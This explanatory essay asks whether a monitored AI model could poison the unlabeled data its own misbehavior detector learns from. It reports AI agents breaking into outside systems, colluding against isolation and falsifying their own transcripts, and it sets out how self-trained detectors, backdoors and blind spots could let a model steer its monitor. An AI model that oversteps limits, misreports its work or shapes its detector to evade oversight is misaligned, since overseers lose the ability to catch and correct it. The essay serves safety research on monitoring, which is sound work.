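# Can a Monitored Model Shape the Unlabeled Data Its Own Detector Learns From?

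## Detectors that learn from unlabeled outputs

A misbehavior detector is a classifier that scores the inputs, outputs or internal states of an AI model, called the monitored model, for signs of harmful or deceptive conduct. Developers use detectors to block dangerous requests, interrupt agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) before they do damage, and search old logs for incidents that nobody noticed.

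Every transcript of a monitored model's work is a potential training example for its detector, so unlabeled examples accumulate by the million. Trusted people have checked and labeled only a few, and harmful examples are especially scarce among these. Machine learning has good methods for learning from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones, but when a detector is trained this way, the monitored model writes some of the data its own detector learns from. Security researchers have studied for some years what a hostile contributor to training data can do, mostly with image classifiers and network intrusion detectors.

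### Text classifiers, prompted judges and activation probes

A text classifier is a language model, often a small one, fine-tuned (trained further) to read a transcript and return a verdict. For *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for misbehavior monitors, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 153,581 samples. Each sample paired a task with a solution or a record of an agent's steps, and the model learned to label each sample as misbehavior or not.

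A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that developers use as a detector without further training. They give it the transcript and a written description of what counts as misbehavior, then ask for a verdict. This takes no specialized training data, which is a large advantage when the misbehavior has hardly ever occurred. However, Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, write that prompting misses some of the robustness and accuracy that fine-tuning can bring. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also point out that checking every interaction with a judge about as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of running the service.

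An activation probe reads the monitored model's internal numerical states instead of its text. A language model processes text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every token each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. For a text of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at some layer, the simplest probe computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j,$$

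where $w$ is a list of learned weights, converts the result into a score between 0 and 1, and raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. The monitored model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill. On requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues got their best probes to roughly the accuracy of prompted Gemini judges at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also chained the two together, with the probe settling the clear cases and a judge taking the uncertain 8%. The chain made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has since put probes of this type into Gemini.

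Probes used to trail judges in accuracy, but the gap may be closing. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on more than a million passages that a language-model judge had labeled. With the alarm threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign transcripts, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agent transcripts, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the much larger Kimi K3.

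Probes do poorly on unfamiliar input. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that neither a better design nor more varied training data was enough alone to fix this. A developer whose detector receives new kinds of traffic every month therefore has a reason to train it on that traffic, labeled or not.

### Why confirmed misbehavior is scarce

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An earlier search had missed the fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

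Those four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 70 million. The search looked for only one type of event, so this figure does not measure misbehavior in general. Lesser misconduct, such as an agent overstating what it has finished, is far more common. But seven transcripts, all from tests that one outside partner built, are very little data for training a classifier to catch the most serious misconduct.

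Labels can also be doubtful when examples are plentiful. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. The label depends on what the model believes and wants, which is often unclear from a transcript. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice is probably repeating a trained behavior, without any aim about what Alice believes. A model that lies after its instructions put it in a story about a liar may only be playing the part. In other cases the prompt seems to change what the model takes to be true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere. Smith and colleagues think labels drawn from a model's written reasoning are sound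 for current models, but doubt that this will last.

A developer typically starts with a seed set, which is a small collection of examples with trusted labels, many of them staged. The developer also has an unlabeled pool, a large collection without trusted labels. The pool is growing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the company's offline monitoring, which reviews transcripts after the fact, to most of the remaining internal use of its frontier models as agents.

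### Three uses for an unlabeled pool

Training on a seed set and an unlabeled pool together is called semi-supervised learning. The idea dates to the 1960s, according to *DoubleMatch* (2022), a paper on a modern variant.

Self-training is the oldest of these methods. The developer trains a classifier on the labeled seed set, runs it on the unlabeled pool, and treats its answers, usually only the confident ones, as labels. These are called pseudo-labels. The developer then retrains the classifier on the seed set plus the pseudo-labeled examples and repeats the cycle.

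A monitor can improve by training on labels it produced itself. Martin and Roger tested this on language-model monitors that can answer either immediately, with a single 1 or 0, or after writing out some reasoning. The reasoned answers are more accurate. Martin and Roger had the model label a dataset using reasoning, trained its immediate answers on those labels, and repeated the process. The training also improved the reasoned answers, so each round started from better labels than the last. After five rounds, the monitor's performance was close to that of one trained on the true labels, though it had seen none of them. The labels in this experiment came from a more careful version of the same model, which is better than training a classifier on its own quick judgments. Also, nobody had written the transcripts with the retraining in mind.

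Consistency regularization instead trains the classifier to give the same answer to two versions of an unlabeled example from the pool, each altered in a way that should not change its meaning. For images, the developer might use a flip or a small shift; for transcripts, a paraphrase would be a natural counterpart. This teaches the classifier to ignore irrelevant detail but provides no information about which answer is correct, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer to both versions incurs no penalty.

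Anomaly detection needs no examples of misbehavior. The developer fits a statistical model of normal behavior to the pool and flags outputs that lie far from it. Although the method uses no explicit pseudo-labels, it in effect labels the entire pool "normal", so its results depend on how much of the pool is normal.

### The FixMatch objective, term by term

FixMatch, which Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, introduced for image classification, combines pseudo-labels with consistency regularization. Many experiments on poisoned unlabeled data use it or one of its close relatives, so the formula is worth reading slowly. Training minimizes a sum of two losses:

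$$\ell = \ell_s + \lambda_u\, \ell_u$$

The supervised loss $\ell_s$ covers the labeled examples. In each training step the classifier sees a batch of $B$ of them:

$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(p_b,\; p_m(y \mid \alpha(x_b))\big)$$

Here $x_b$ is an example, $p_b$ is its trusted label, and $\alpha$ is a weak alteration (for images, a flip or a small shift). The classifier's output, $p_m(y \mid \cdot)$, is a probability for each possible answer. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which for a definite label is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to that label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

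The unsupervised loss $\ell_u$ covers a second batch, of $N = \mu B$ examples $u_b$ without labels, where $\mu$ is the number of unlabeled examples for each labeled one:

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N} g_b\; H\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p_m(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

To compute the loss on unlabeled examples, the classifier assigns probabilities $q_b = p_m(y \mid \alpha(u_b))$ to the possible answers for a weakly altered version of each example. If the highest probability reaches the confidence threshold $\tau$, the factor $g_b$ is 1 and the most probable answer becomes the pseudo-label $\hat{q}_b$. Otherwise, $g_b$ is 0 and the example drops out of the sum. The classifier is then penalized to the extent that its prediction for a strongly altered version of the same image, $\mathcal{A}(u_b)$, differs from the pseudo-label. The weight $\lambda_u$ sets how much this loss counts relative to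 the supervised loss.

In most of their experiments, Sohn and colleagues set $\tau = 0.95$, $\lambda_u = 1$, $\mu = 7$ and $B = 64$, so each step used 64 labeled images and 448 unlabeled ones.

A misbehavior detector can take the classifier's place. Suppose it gives "benign" a probability of 0.97 on a lightly reworded transcript. That passes the threshold, so "benign" becomes the label. On a heavily reworded version, the detector gives "benign" a probability of only 0.70. The loss for this transcript is $-\ln 0.70 \approx 0.36$, and the training step pushes the 0.70 upward. If the first probability had been 0.93, it would have missed the threshold and the transcript would have added nothing to the loss.

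The calculation would be the same if the transcript actually recorded sabotage. The target $p_b$ in $\ell_s$ came from a person, but the target $\hat{q}_b$ in $\ell_u$ is a guess the detector made a moment earlier, so the detector is training on its own output. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) likewise describes how the classifier's current predictions supervise the training of its next weights. The threshold removes many errors by screening out uncertain guesses, but confident guesses pass whether they are right or wrong.

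The balance also changes during training. Early on, few predictions reach 0.95, so the unlabeled loss is small and the seed set dominates. As the classifier grows more confident, more of the pool passes the threshold. Sohn and colleagues regard this as a built-in curriculum, with the easy examples first. It also increases the pool's influence, whether or not the confidence is justified.

The method still works very well on clean data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labeled images, while pseudo-labeling without the consistency part reached about 50%. With only four labeled images per category, FixMatch reached 88.61%. In these tests, every category was equally common in the unlabeled pool. A detector's pool is overwhelmingly benign, so nearly all of its confident pseudo-labels will be "benign", and the seed set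 covers the harmful exceptions worst.

### A detector that retrained itself for ten months

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest test of self-training on a detector for language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The paper concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are reusable texts (the "exploit") to which a user can attach any harmful request (the "payload").

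Piet and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 900 jailbreaks came from internet forums, after a good deal of relabeling by hand. The other 3,000 come from a simulation based on archived vote counts from JailbreakChat, a website where users shared and rated exploits. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks, favoring those that were popular or rising at the time. These 3,000 prompts use only 76 exploits with different payloads attached, so the same exploits recur often. That repetition probably makes them easier to detect than truly new attacks would be.

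The detector was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, fine-tuned on the first month of prompts with human labels. Without retraining, its rate of missed attacks rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. In the self-training version, which used no human labels after the first month, the current detector labeled each week's new prompts. Piet and colleagues added these prompts to the training set, treating the detector's labels as correct, and retrained the detector on everything collected so far. The new detector then handled the next week's prompts.

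At a false positive rate of 0.1% (one false alarm per thousand benign prompts), the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. Piet and colleagues also retrained a detector every week with true labels for every prompt, which would cost far too much in practice, and it missed 0.3% as well. Ten repetitions with different random seeds gave nearly the same numbers for both retrained versions. Piet and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks changing slowly. Each week's attacks looked enough like the previous week's for the detector to label them correctly, and training on those labels prepared it for the next week's attacks.

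Further runs showed that the result depended on the starting conditions. The table gives the share of jailbreaks each version caught at a 1% false positive rate, with weekly retraining.

| Detector and seed set | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, one month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, one week | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
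| TinyLlama (a smaller model), one month | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Classification layer on a frozen Llama model, one month | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With one week of seed data, self-training did slightly worse than no retraining and could not reach the 0.1% false positive rate. Retraining less often made the results even worse. These were single runs, so a drop of half a point may be noise. The gap between self-labels and true labels is less likely to be chance, since it exceeds two points in one case and four or five in two others.

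The last row is relevant to activation probes. In that setup, Piet and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a classification layer on top of it. A probe works similarly, except that it reads the activations of the monitored model. This detector was the best in the table when trained on true labels, but it got worse when trained on its own labels. One run on one model proves little, but it gives no reason to assume that probes would succeed as the fully fine-tuned model did.

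Retraining on only the half of the data the detector was least certain about also backfired. It lowered the detection rate from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below that of the detector that was never retrained. Fresh labels would help most on these uncertain examples, but they are also the ones the detector itself most often labels wrongly.

Piet and colleagues knew that self-training would fail against an attack unlike anything in the seed set, so they built a second method, active monitoring, which tests what a suspected jailbreak does. It starts when a separate moderation tool rates a chatbot's response as harmful. A language model then splits the user's prompt into the exploit and the payload, which is the harmful request. The system attaches ten known harmful requests to the exploit, one for each of ten types of harm, and sends the new prompts to Mistral-7B, an inexpensive open model. If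 the responses show at least five different types of harm, the original prompt counts as a jailbreak. An ordinary harmful question doesn't count as a jailbreak, because swapping the payload removes whatever caused the harmful response. Neither does a long role-play prompt that keeps producing one type of harm regardless of the payload.

Active monitoring involves no training, so it has no training set to influence. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful response and 81.5% of all attempts. It does worse than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks. Because of the false alarms, Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag new threats for human analysts and caution against letting it relabel training data automatically.

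These results are weaker evidence about a detector that learns from a monitored model's outputs than the headline figures suggest, partly because Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either do not know about the detector or do not tailor their jailbreaks to get past it. The people who wrote the 2023 jailbreaks were trying to fool a chatbot and were not considering how their prompts might steer a classifier's weekly retraining. Self-training was safe because their jailbreaks changed slowly, and an attacker who knew about the retraining would have no reason to keep to that pace.

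The other limit is that the self-trained detector reads users' prompts before the chatbot responds. The chatbot's outputs never enter the detector's training data, so the chatbot has no influence on what the detector learns. When the unlabeled pool consists of the monitored model's own transcripts, however, the model has written much of the text that the pseudo-labels depend on.

Anthropic's assessment reports that new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, were tested and would have missed the most serious of the company's incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model's reasoning described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted the description. These monitors did not train on their own verdicts, but one that did would have stored this transcript as an example of acceptable conduct.

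### Poisoning and blind spots

Data poisoning means influencing a trained system by adding or altering its training data. The poisoning share is the fraction of the training data that the poisoning party controls. Carlini distinguishes poisoning attacks by their goals, which matters for a misbehavior detector because some effects are much easier to notice than others.

Carlini calls poisoning "indiscriminate" when it lowers the classifier's overall accuracy. In an older experiment that Carlini cites, researchers reduced a spam filter's accuracy to chance by altering 1% of its training data. A developer who sets aside trusted examples for testing would notice such damage at once.

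A targeted error changes the verdict on one input the attacker picked in advance, for example by making the detector pass a transcript it should flag. The detector's other verdicts stay the same, so a test catches the error only if it includes that transcript.

A backdoor lies somewhere between the two. The poisoned classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer for any input that contains a certain marker, the backdoor trigger, and behaves normally on all other inputs. In an image, the trigger might be a small pattern in one corner. Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the percentage of attempts in which the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. They also report accuracy on inputs without the trigger, because a good backdoor leaves it nearly unchanged.

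The worrying outcome for a detector is a blind spot, a kind of misbehavior that it misses although its overall accuracy looks normal. A backdoor creates a blind spot for all misbehavior that carries the trigger, but a blind spot can also form without a trigger and cover a whole category of conduct. If a test set contains 1,000 harmful transcripts and only five belong to that category, a detector that misses all five can still catch 99.5% of the harmful transcripts.

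Piet and colleagues found a blind spot in their own detector. They generated 2,800 prompts with AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods that search for text which breaks a model's safety training. Neither method appears in their dataset. Most of the prompts drew a harmful response from the model. The self-trained detector, which caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the benchmark, caught only 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the successful GCG prompts. Active monitoring caught 51% and 79%, respectively. The self-trained detector missed so many because it had never trained on similar prompts, not because anyone had poisoned it. The benchmark score did not reveal this gap, and it could also fail to reveal a blind spot that someone had planted through the unlabeled pool.

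## What a monitored model can and cannot control

The worry that a monitored model could shape its own detector is an argument with five premises:

1. The model's outputs enter the detector's training data.
2. The labels on those outputs come from the detector or from patterns in the data, and no trusted person checks them.
3. The model has latitude in what it writes.
4. The model has enough information about the detector to tell which outputs would mislead it.
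5. Many separate runs of the model push the detector in the same direction.

If all five premises hold, a model could deliberately create a blind spot in its detector. An accidental blind spot doesn't require the premise about information, because training data can become skewed without anyone understanding how the detector works.

### Deployment traffic in the training set

Developers do train detectors on deployment traffic. Alfano and colleagues trained their cyber-misuse probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model, on 52,387 conversations, of which 27,994 (53%) came from deployment. Another 17,212 came from automated red-teaming, in which one agent tries to get another to misbehave, and two outside vendors supplied the rest.

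Some of the transcripts record the work of other models. The researchers ran these through a frozen copy of Beam to obtain activations, so the probe learned entirely from Beam's internal processing, even though Beam often had not written the text.

The same experiments support using more deployment data. With the alarm threshold set to flag 1% of benign transcripts, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful transcripts from the red-teaming system but only 72.7% of those from deployment. Its accuracy also rose as the training set grew to about a million labeled passages, with no clear plateau.

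OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic with four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to the findings. Such a system routinely produces verdicts on transcripts, and a developer who wanted to retrain the cheapest layer would be strongly tempted to use them. So the premise about training data is true of at least one current detector, and developers face commercial and technical pressure to make it true of more.

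### Labels from a judge, labels from people

The premise about labels is shakier because in Alfano and colleagues' pipeline, a language-model judge, rather than the probe, labels the probe's training data. The judge first splits each conversation into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. It then works through a fixed graph of questions about the developer's cyber policy. When an answer is uncertain, it moves to a more specific question or follows both branches. It labels a chunk only if every branch it could reach ends in the same verdict.

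This serves the same purpose as the confidence threshold in FixMatch, except that the confidence is the judge's. A self-trained detector reinforces its own confident errors, whereas a probe here is penalized for them because it is trained against the judge's label. The judge labeled 1,041,072 training chunks this way, 233,735 of them as harmful.

Chunks the judge could not decide on stay in the conversation as context. They add nothing directly to the loss, but they affect the probe's running memory of the conversation and, through it, the loss on later chunks. Alfano and colleagues also leave them out of the evaluation, so a probe could do badly on this ambiguous conduct without lowering its test score.

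The judge also made mistakes. In transcripts that contained harm somewhere, the probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks that the judge had labeled benign, compared with 0.80% in wholly benign transcripts. When the researchers read these flagged chunks, many seemed to contain harm that the judge had missed. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the probe learned the general pattern without copying every error. But the probe can only do this when the errors are scattered among correct labels on similar chunks. If the judge always labeled one kind of harmful conduct benign, the probe would have no correct labels for that conduct to learn from.

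Judges can make consistent errors of this kind. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, a transcript in which a coding agent asked to fix a bug looked through the project's version history, which contained the finished fix. The judge called this "a routine investigation step". It changed its verdict only after reading a report describing the exploit. If the same judge had labeled a large pool, it would probably have marked most instances of the exploit as benign.

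Zhong and colleagues' own tool, also named Hodoscope, uses unlabeled transcripts without assigning any safety labels. It starts from groups of transcripts, for example from several models attempting the same benchmark. A language model summarizes the purpose of each action and leaves out details of the particular task. The tool then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. For each group $g$ out of $K$, it computes at every point $p$

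$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p),$$

where $\hat{f}_g(p)$ is the density of that group's actions around $p$. A high value marks something that one group does much more than the others. A person then reads a few actions from that part of the map and decides whether they are a problem.

On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the organizers have deleted, the map showed a cluster of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 recovered the original code from the project's history. After the maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. Across three test cases, a reviewer following the tool's ranking would reach the first confirmed misbehavior after one to four actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 for random sampling.

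Hodoscope relies on people for verdicts, so the detector does not confirm its own guesses. But the monitored model's outputs still affect what those people are shown. Misbehavior that is equally common in every group leaves $\Delta_g$ near zero, so a model that misbehaves at the same rate in every setting would not stand out unless the developer compared it with a better-behaved model.

### When unreviewed outputs count as benign

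Treating the whole pool as benign is much cheaper than paying for judges and reviewers, and when misbehavior is rare, it is correct for almost every example.

There is some evidence that the extra benign data helps. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognize spam emails and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples. They compared training sets with as many negatives as positives to sets with 1,750 negatives (for spam) or 340 (for dishonesty). They measured AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For the five best probes, the additional negatives raised AUC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. It was also small (0.012) when probes trained on emails were tested on text messages, and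 the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate fell slightly.

Tyagi and Heimersheim recommend using large amounts of normal data to detect rare misalignment. But their negative examples came from labeled datasets, so the experiment does not test what happens when some of the "normal" data is unnoticed misbehavior.

A small calculation shows when this matters. Take one kind of misbehavior that looks like nothing benign. Suppose it makes up a fraction $a$ of the trusted harmful examples and a fraction $b$ of the pool, where it counts as benign. If harmful and benign examples carry equal total weight in training, the part of the cross-entropy loss that depends on the detector's score $s$ for this kind is proportional to

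$$-a \ln s - b \ln (1-s), \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad s = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Suppose the seed set holds 100 harmful transcripts, one of them of this kind, and the pool holds a million transcripts, 100 of them of this kind. Then $a = 0.01$, $b = 0.0001$, and the best score is about 0.99, because the one trusted example outweighs the 100 wrong labels. This depends on the weighting, which Alfano and colleagues use for their probe and Tyagi and Heimersheim use for their linear probes. If every transcript counted the same, the best score would be about 0.01, because there are 100 wrong labels for the one trusted example.

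If the seed set has no example of this kind, $a$ is zero and so is the best score, however small $b$ is. A real probe generalizes from related misconduct, so its score would seldom reach zero, but training would push it toward zero. Assuming that the pool is benign is thus fairly safe for misbehavior the developer already knows about, but least safe for new kinds, which are a main reason for collecting unlabeled data.

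Developers could try to fill such gaps with synthetic examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write additional spam, and doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Accuracy got worse when they increased the positives to ten or twenty times the original number, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated text. They also raise the possibility that only a misaligned system could produce new examples of its own misalignment, and that people could not easily check the examples' quality or variety. A developer who used those examples would let the monitored model influence the seed set as well as the pool.

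### How the model differs from an outside poisoner

In security research on poisoning, the attacker is usually an outsider, such as someone who posts images on a website that a developer later scrapes. The monitored model is in a different position.

| | Outside poisoner | Monitored model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the pool | Usually small | Takes part in nearly every transcript |
| Choice of content | Free | Users set the tasks, and the output has to do the job |
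| Seed set | Sometimes public | Usually hidden |
| Date of retraining | Sometimes predictable | Usually hidden |
| Feedback | Can often train a similar classifier and experiment on it | At most, a blocked action during a run |
| Memory between contributions | Can plan over months | None, unless the developer provides it |

The monitored model's great advantage is the share of the text it writes, although "nearly every transcript" overstates that share. In the test set that Alfano and colleagues used, user requests made up about 24% of the scored chunks. The assistant's reasoning, answers and actions made up the other 76%, but some of those assistants were models other than Beam. Still, the monitored model may write most of a training set, and an outsider who controlled even a few percent of one would be unusually well placed.

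A monitored model's control over any one transcript is much weaker. An outsider can submit whatever example would do the most damage, but the model has to respond to the task it is given. A coding assistant writes about tax software because a user has a problem with it, and if the answer served some other purpose at the expense of the fix, the user would complain or a test would fail. The model can still choose features of a good answer, such as its wording, order and level of detail, so it can form consistent habits. Producing a rare example near the border between harmful and benign conduct is harder, because the model has to wait for a task that calls for one.

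Agents have more latitude than chatbots because they choose many intermediate steps that no user asked for or will read. As developers give agents longer tasks, the premise that a monitored model has such latitude becomes easier to satisfy.

These differences make it hard to apply results from the poisoning literature to a monitored model. Experiments with a tiny share of perfectly chosen examples assume more control over each transcript than the model has, but fewer transcripts. Many defenses also assume that suspicious examples are a minority in otherwise clean data, which isn't true when the model writes most of the pool.

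A model that wants to influence its detector is probably limited most by a lack of information. General knowledge is easy to get, since developers publish detailed accounts of how their probes work, and later models may well train on those accounts. But a model can't learn from them which transcripts are in the seed set, whether a given conversation will enter the pool, or what the current detector gets wrong.

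Agents' attempts to work out how an evaluation judges them can go badly, as the largest recent case shows. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, covers a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret "flag" as proof. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours they found a way to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they did not use it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had not built that check. Hundreds of agents then spent days researching ways around it.

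A single model can make the same sort of mistake. In research on "metagaming", its term for reasoning about how a task will be graded, OpenAI describes how a model may recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction.

Such failures offer only limited reassurance. The ExploitGym agents were wrong about one check, but they quickly worked out the flag system, and future models will know more. Still, to poison a detector, a model must predict the effects of training that happens weeks later, out of its sight, on data that someone else selects. That seems harder than guessing the rules of a test in progress.

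### Selection without a plan

A detector's verdicts can change the data it later learns from, even if no model reasons about the detector. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such feedback. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank's forecast that a borrower will default can lead to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

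In the usual notation, $\theta$ stands for a classifier's parameters, $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss on a labeled example $z$, and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of examples that results once the classifier is in use. Repeated retraining means fitting each new version to the data that the previous version produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

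A classifier is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same classifier again:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

It is performatively optimal if no other classifier would do better on the data that the other classifier would itself bring about:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

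The two definitions differ only in what $D$ depends on. The data stay fixed during the search for a stable classifier's parameters, while the search for an optimal one accounts for how each candidate would change the data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) restates the result that an optimal classifier's loss in deployment is never higher than a stable one's. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the definitions so that $D$ depends on the classifier's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits a misbehavior detector because agents and users respond to its verdicts and never see its weights.

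Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point with nearly minimal loss under certain conditions, roughly that the data do not react too strongly to changes in the classifier. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that a stable classifier can still be far from optimal.

An invented example shows how a detector could settle at a bad stable point. Suppose an agent commits 100 acts of misbehavior A and 100 of misbehavior B every month, and neither kind resembles anything benign. The detector catches 90 of the A cases and 40 of the B cases. The developer labels the caught cases harmful and everything else benign, then trains a new detector on the month's data, counting every example equally. If the new detector cannot tell cases of the same kind apart, its best score for each kind is the share labeled harmful, which is 0.9 for A and 0.4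 for B. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, it flags every A case and no B case.

Next month's data contain 100 A cases labeled harmful and 100 B cases labeled benign. Another round of retraining changes nothing, because the labels all match the detector's predictions and its measured error on both kinds is therefore zero. The detector now misses 100 B cases a month, up from 60, even though the agent has not changed its behavior.

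In practice, behavior would probably shift as well. If the detector blocks all 100 A cases and half of those agents retry in a way that amounts to B, the monthly number of B cases rises to 150. This can happen even if the agents know nothing about the detector, as long as they keep trying until something works. Users who rephrase a blocked request would have the same effect, as would a developer who replaced a model that set off many alarms with one that set off few.

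The example also shows where a misbehavior detector fits the theory poorly. In the original framework, the true outcome is eventually observed. The borrower repays the loan or defaults, whatever the bank predicted, so retraining can correct errors. A developer often never learns that an unflagged transcript contained sabotage, so the recorded label is just the detector's earlier prediction. The convergence results of Perdomo and colleagues therefore give a developer less assurance than they would give a bank. If people occasionally reviewed randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, they would supply some of the missing outcomes, although random samples seldom include very rare misconduct.

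Selection also makes the premise about separate runs easier to satisfy. Copies of one model share weights and therefore habits, so a million of their transcripts are less varied than a million from different authors, and a quirk that fools the detector once is likely to recur. Separate runs can thus influence the data in the same direction without communication or intent.

### Evidence on intent and coordination

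To poison training data deliberately, a model would have to consider how its outputs affect later training, and at least one current model sometimes does. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe transcripts from routine evaluations at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its outputs, and that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later. The tests did not mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning.

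In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted it to have. The same reasoning could lead a misaligned model to behave well in training so that training doesn't change its goals. Højmark and Newman think this way of reasoning most likely came from reinforcement learning, where the model had learned to reason at length about what would earn a reward.

These transcripts concern a model's own training, where an action has a fairly direct effect because training makes the model more or less likely to repeat it. A detector is a separate system. To influence it, a model would have to suspect that the detector learns from the model's transcripts and have some idea which way a given transcript would shift the detector. Reasoning about training is necessary for this but far from sufficient.

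A run that poisons the detector's training data by writing a misleading transcript gains nothing from it, because the detector changes only later, to the advantage of other runs. Agents that care only about their own task may therefore have little reason to do it. The ExploitGym agents are partial evidence that some agents will help others anyway. Developers had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the rest.

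The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it on a small scale. A detector trained on such transcripts can learn from wrong labels, because even a careful judge can mislabel a transcript that does not match what happened.

None of this shows a model poisoning its own detector. GLM-5.3 reasoned about its own training, and the ExploitGym agents were trying to pass a test. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, studies when a backdoor planted in a safety classifier through its training data can go undetected by testers who see only the classifier's answers.

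A direct experiment would retrain one detector for several rounds on one model's transcripts, and a second detector on another model's transcripts of the same tasks. If only the first detector developed blind spots that matched its own model's misbehavior, that model's writing would be the likely cause. Distinguishing intent from selection would also require comparing runs in which the model has been told about the retraining with runs in which it has not.

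## Wrong labels spread along a chain of unlabeled examples

Carlini's 2021 attack on image classifiers shows how someone who controls only unlabeled data can make a classifier learn a wrong label of their choice. The classifier produces the wrong label itself, through a series of small steps that each look reasonable.

Semi-supervised learning relies on classifiers giving similar answers to similar inputs. Once a classifier has learned a labeled image, it also becomes confident about similar unlabeled images. Training on the pseudo-labels it gives those images then makes it confident about images slightly less similar to the labeled one. On clean data, the classifier can repeat this process to sort a large pool of images using only a few labels.

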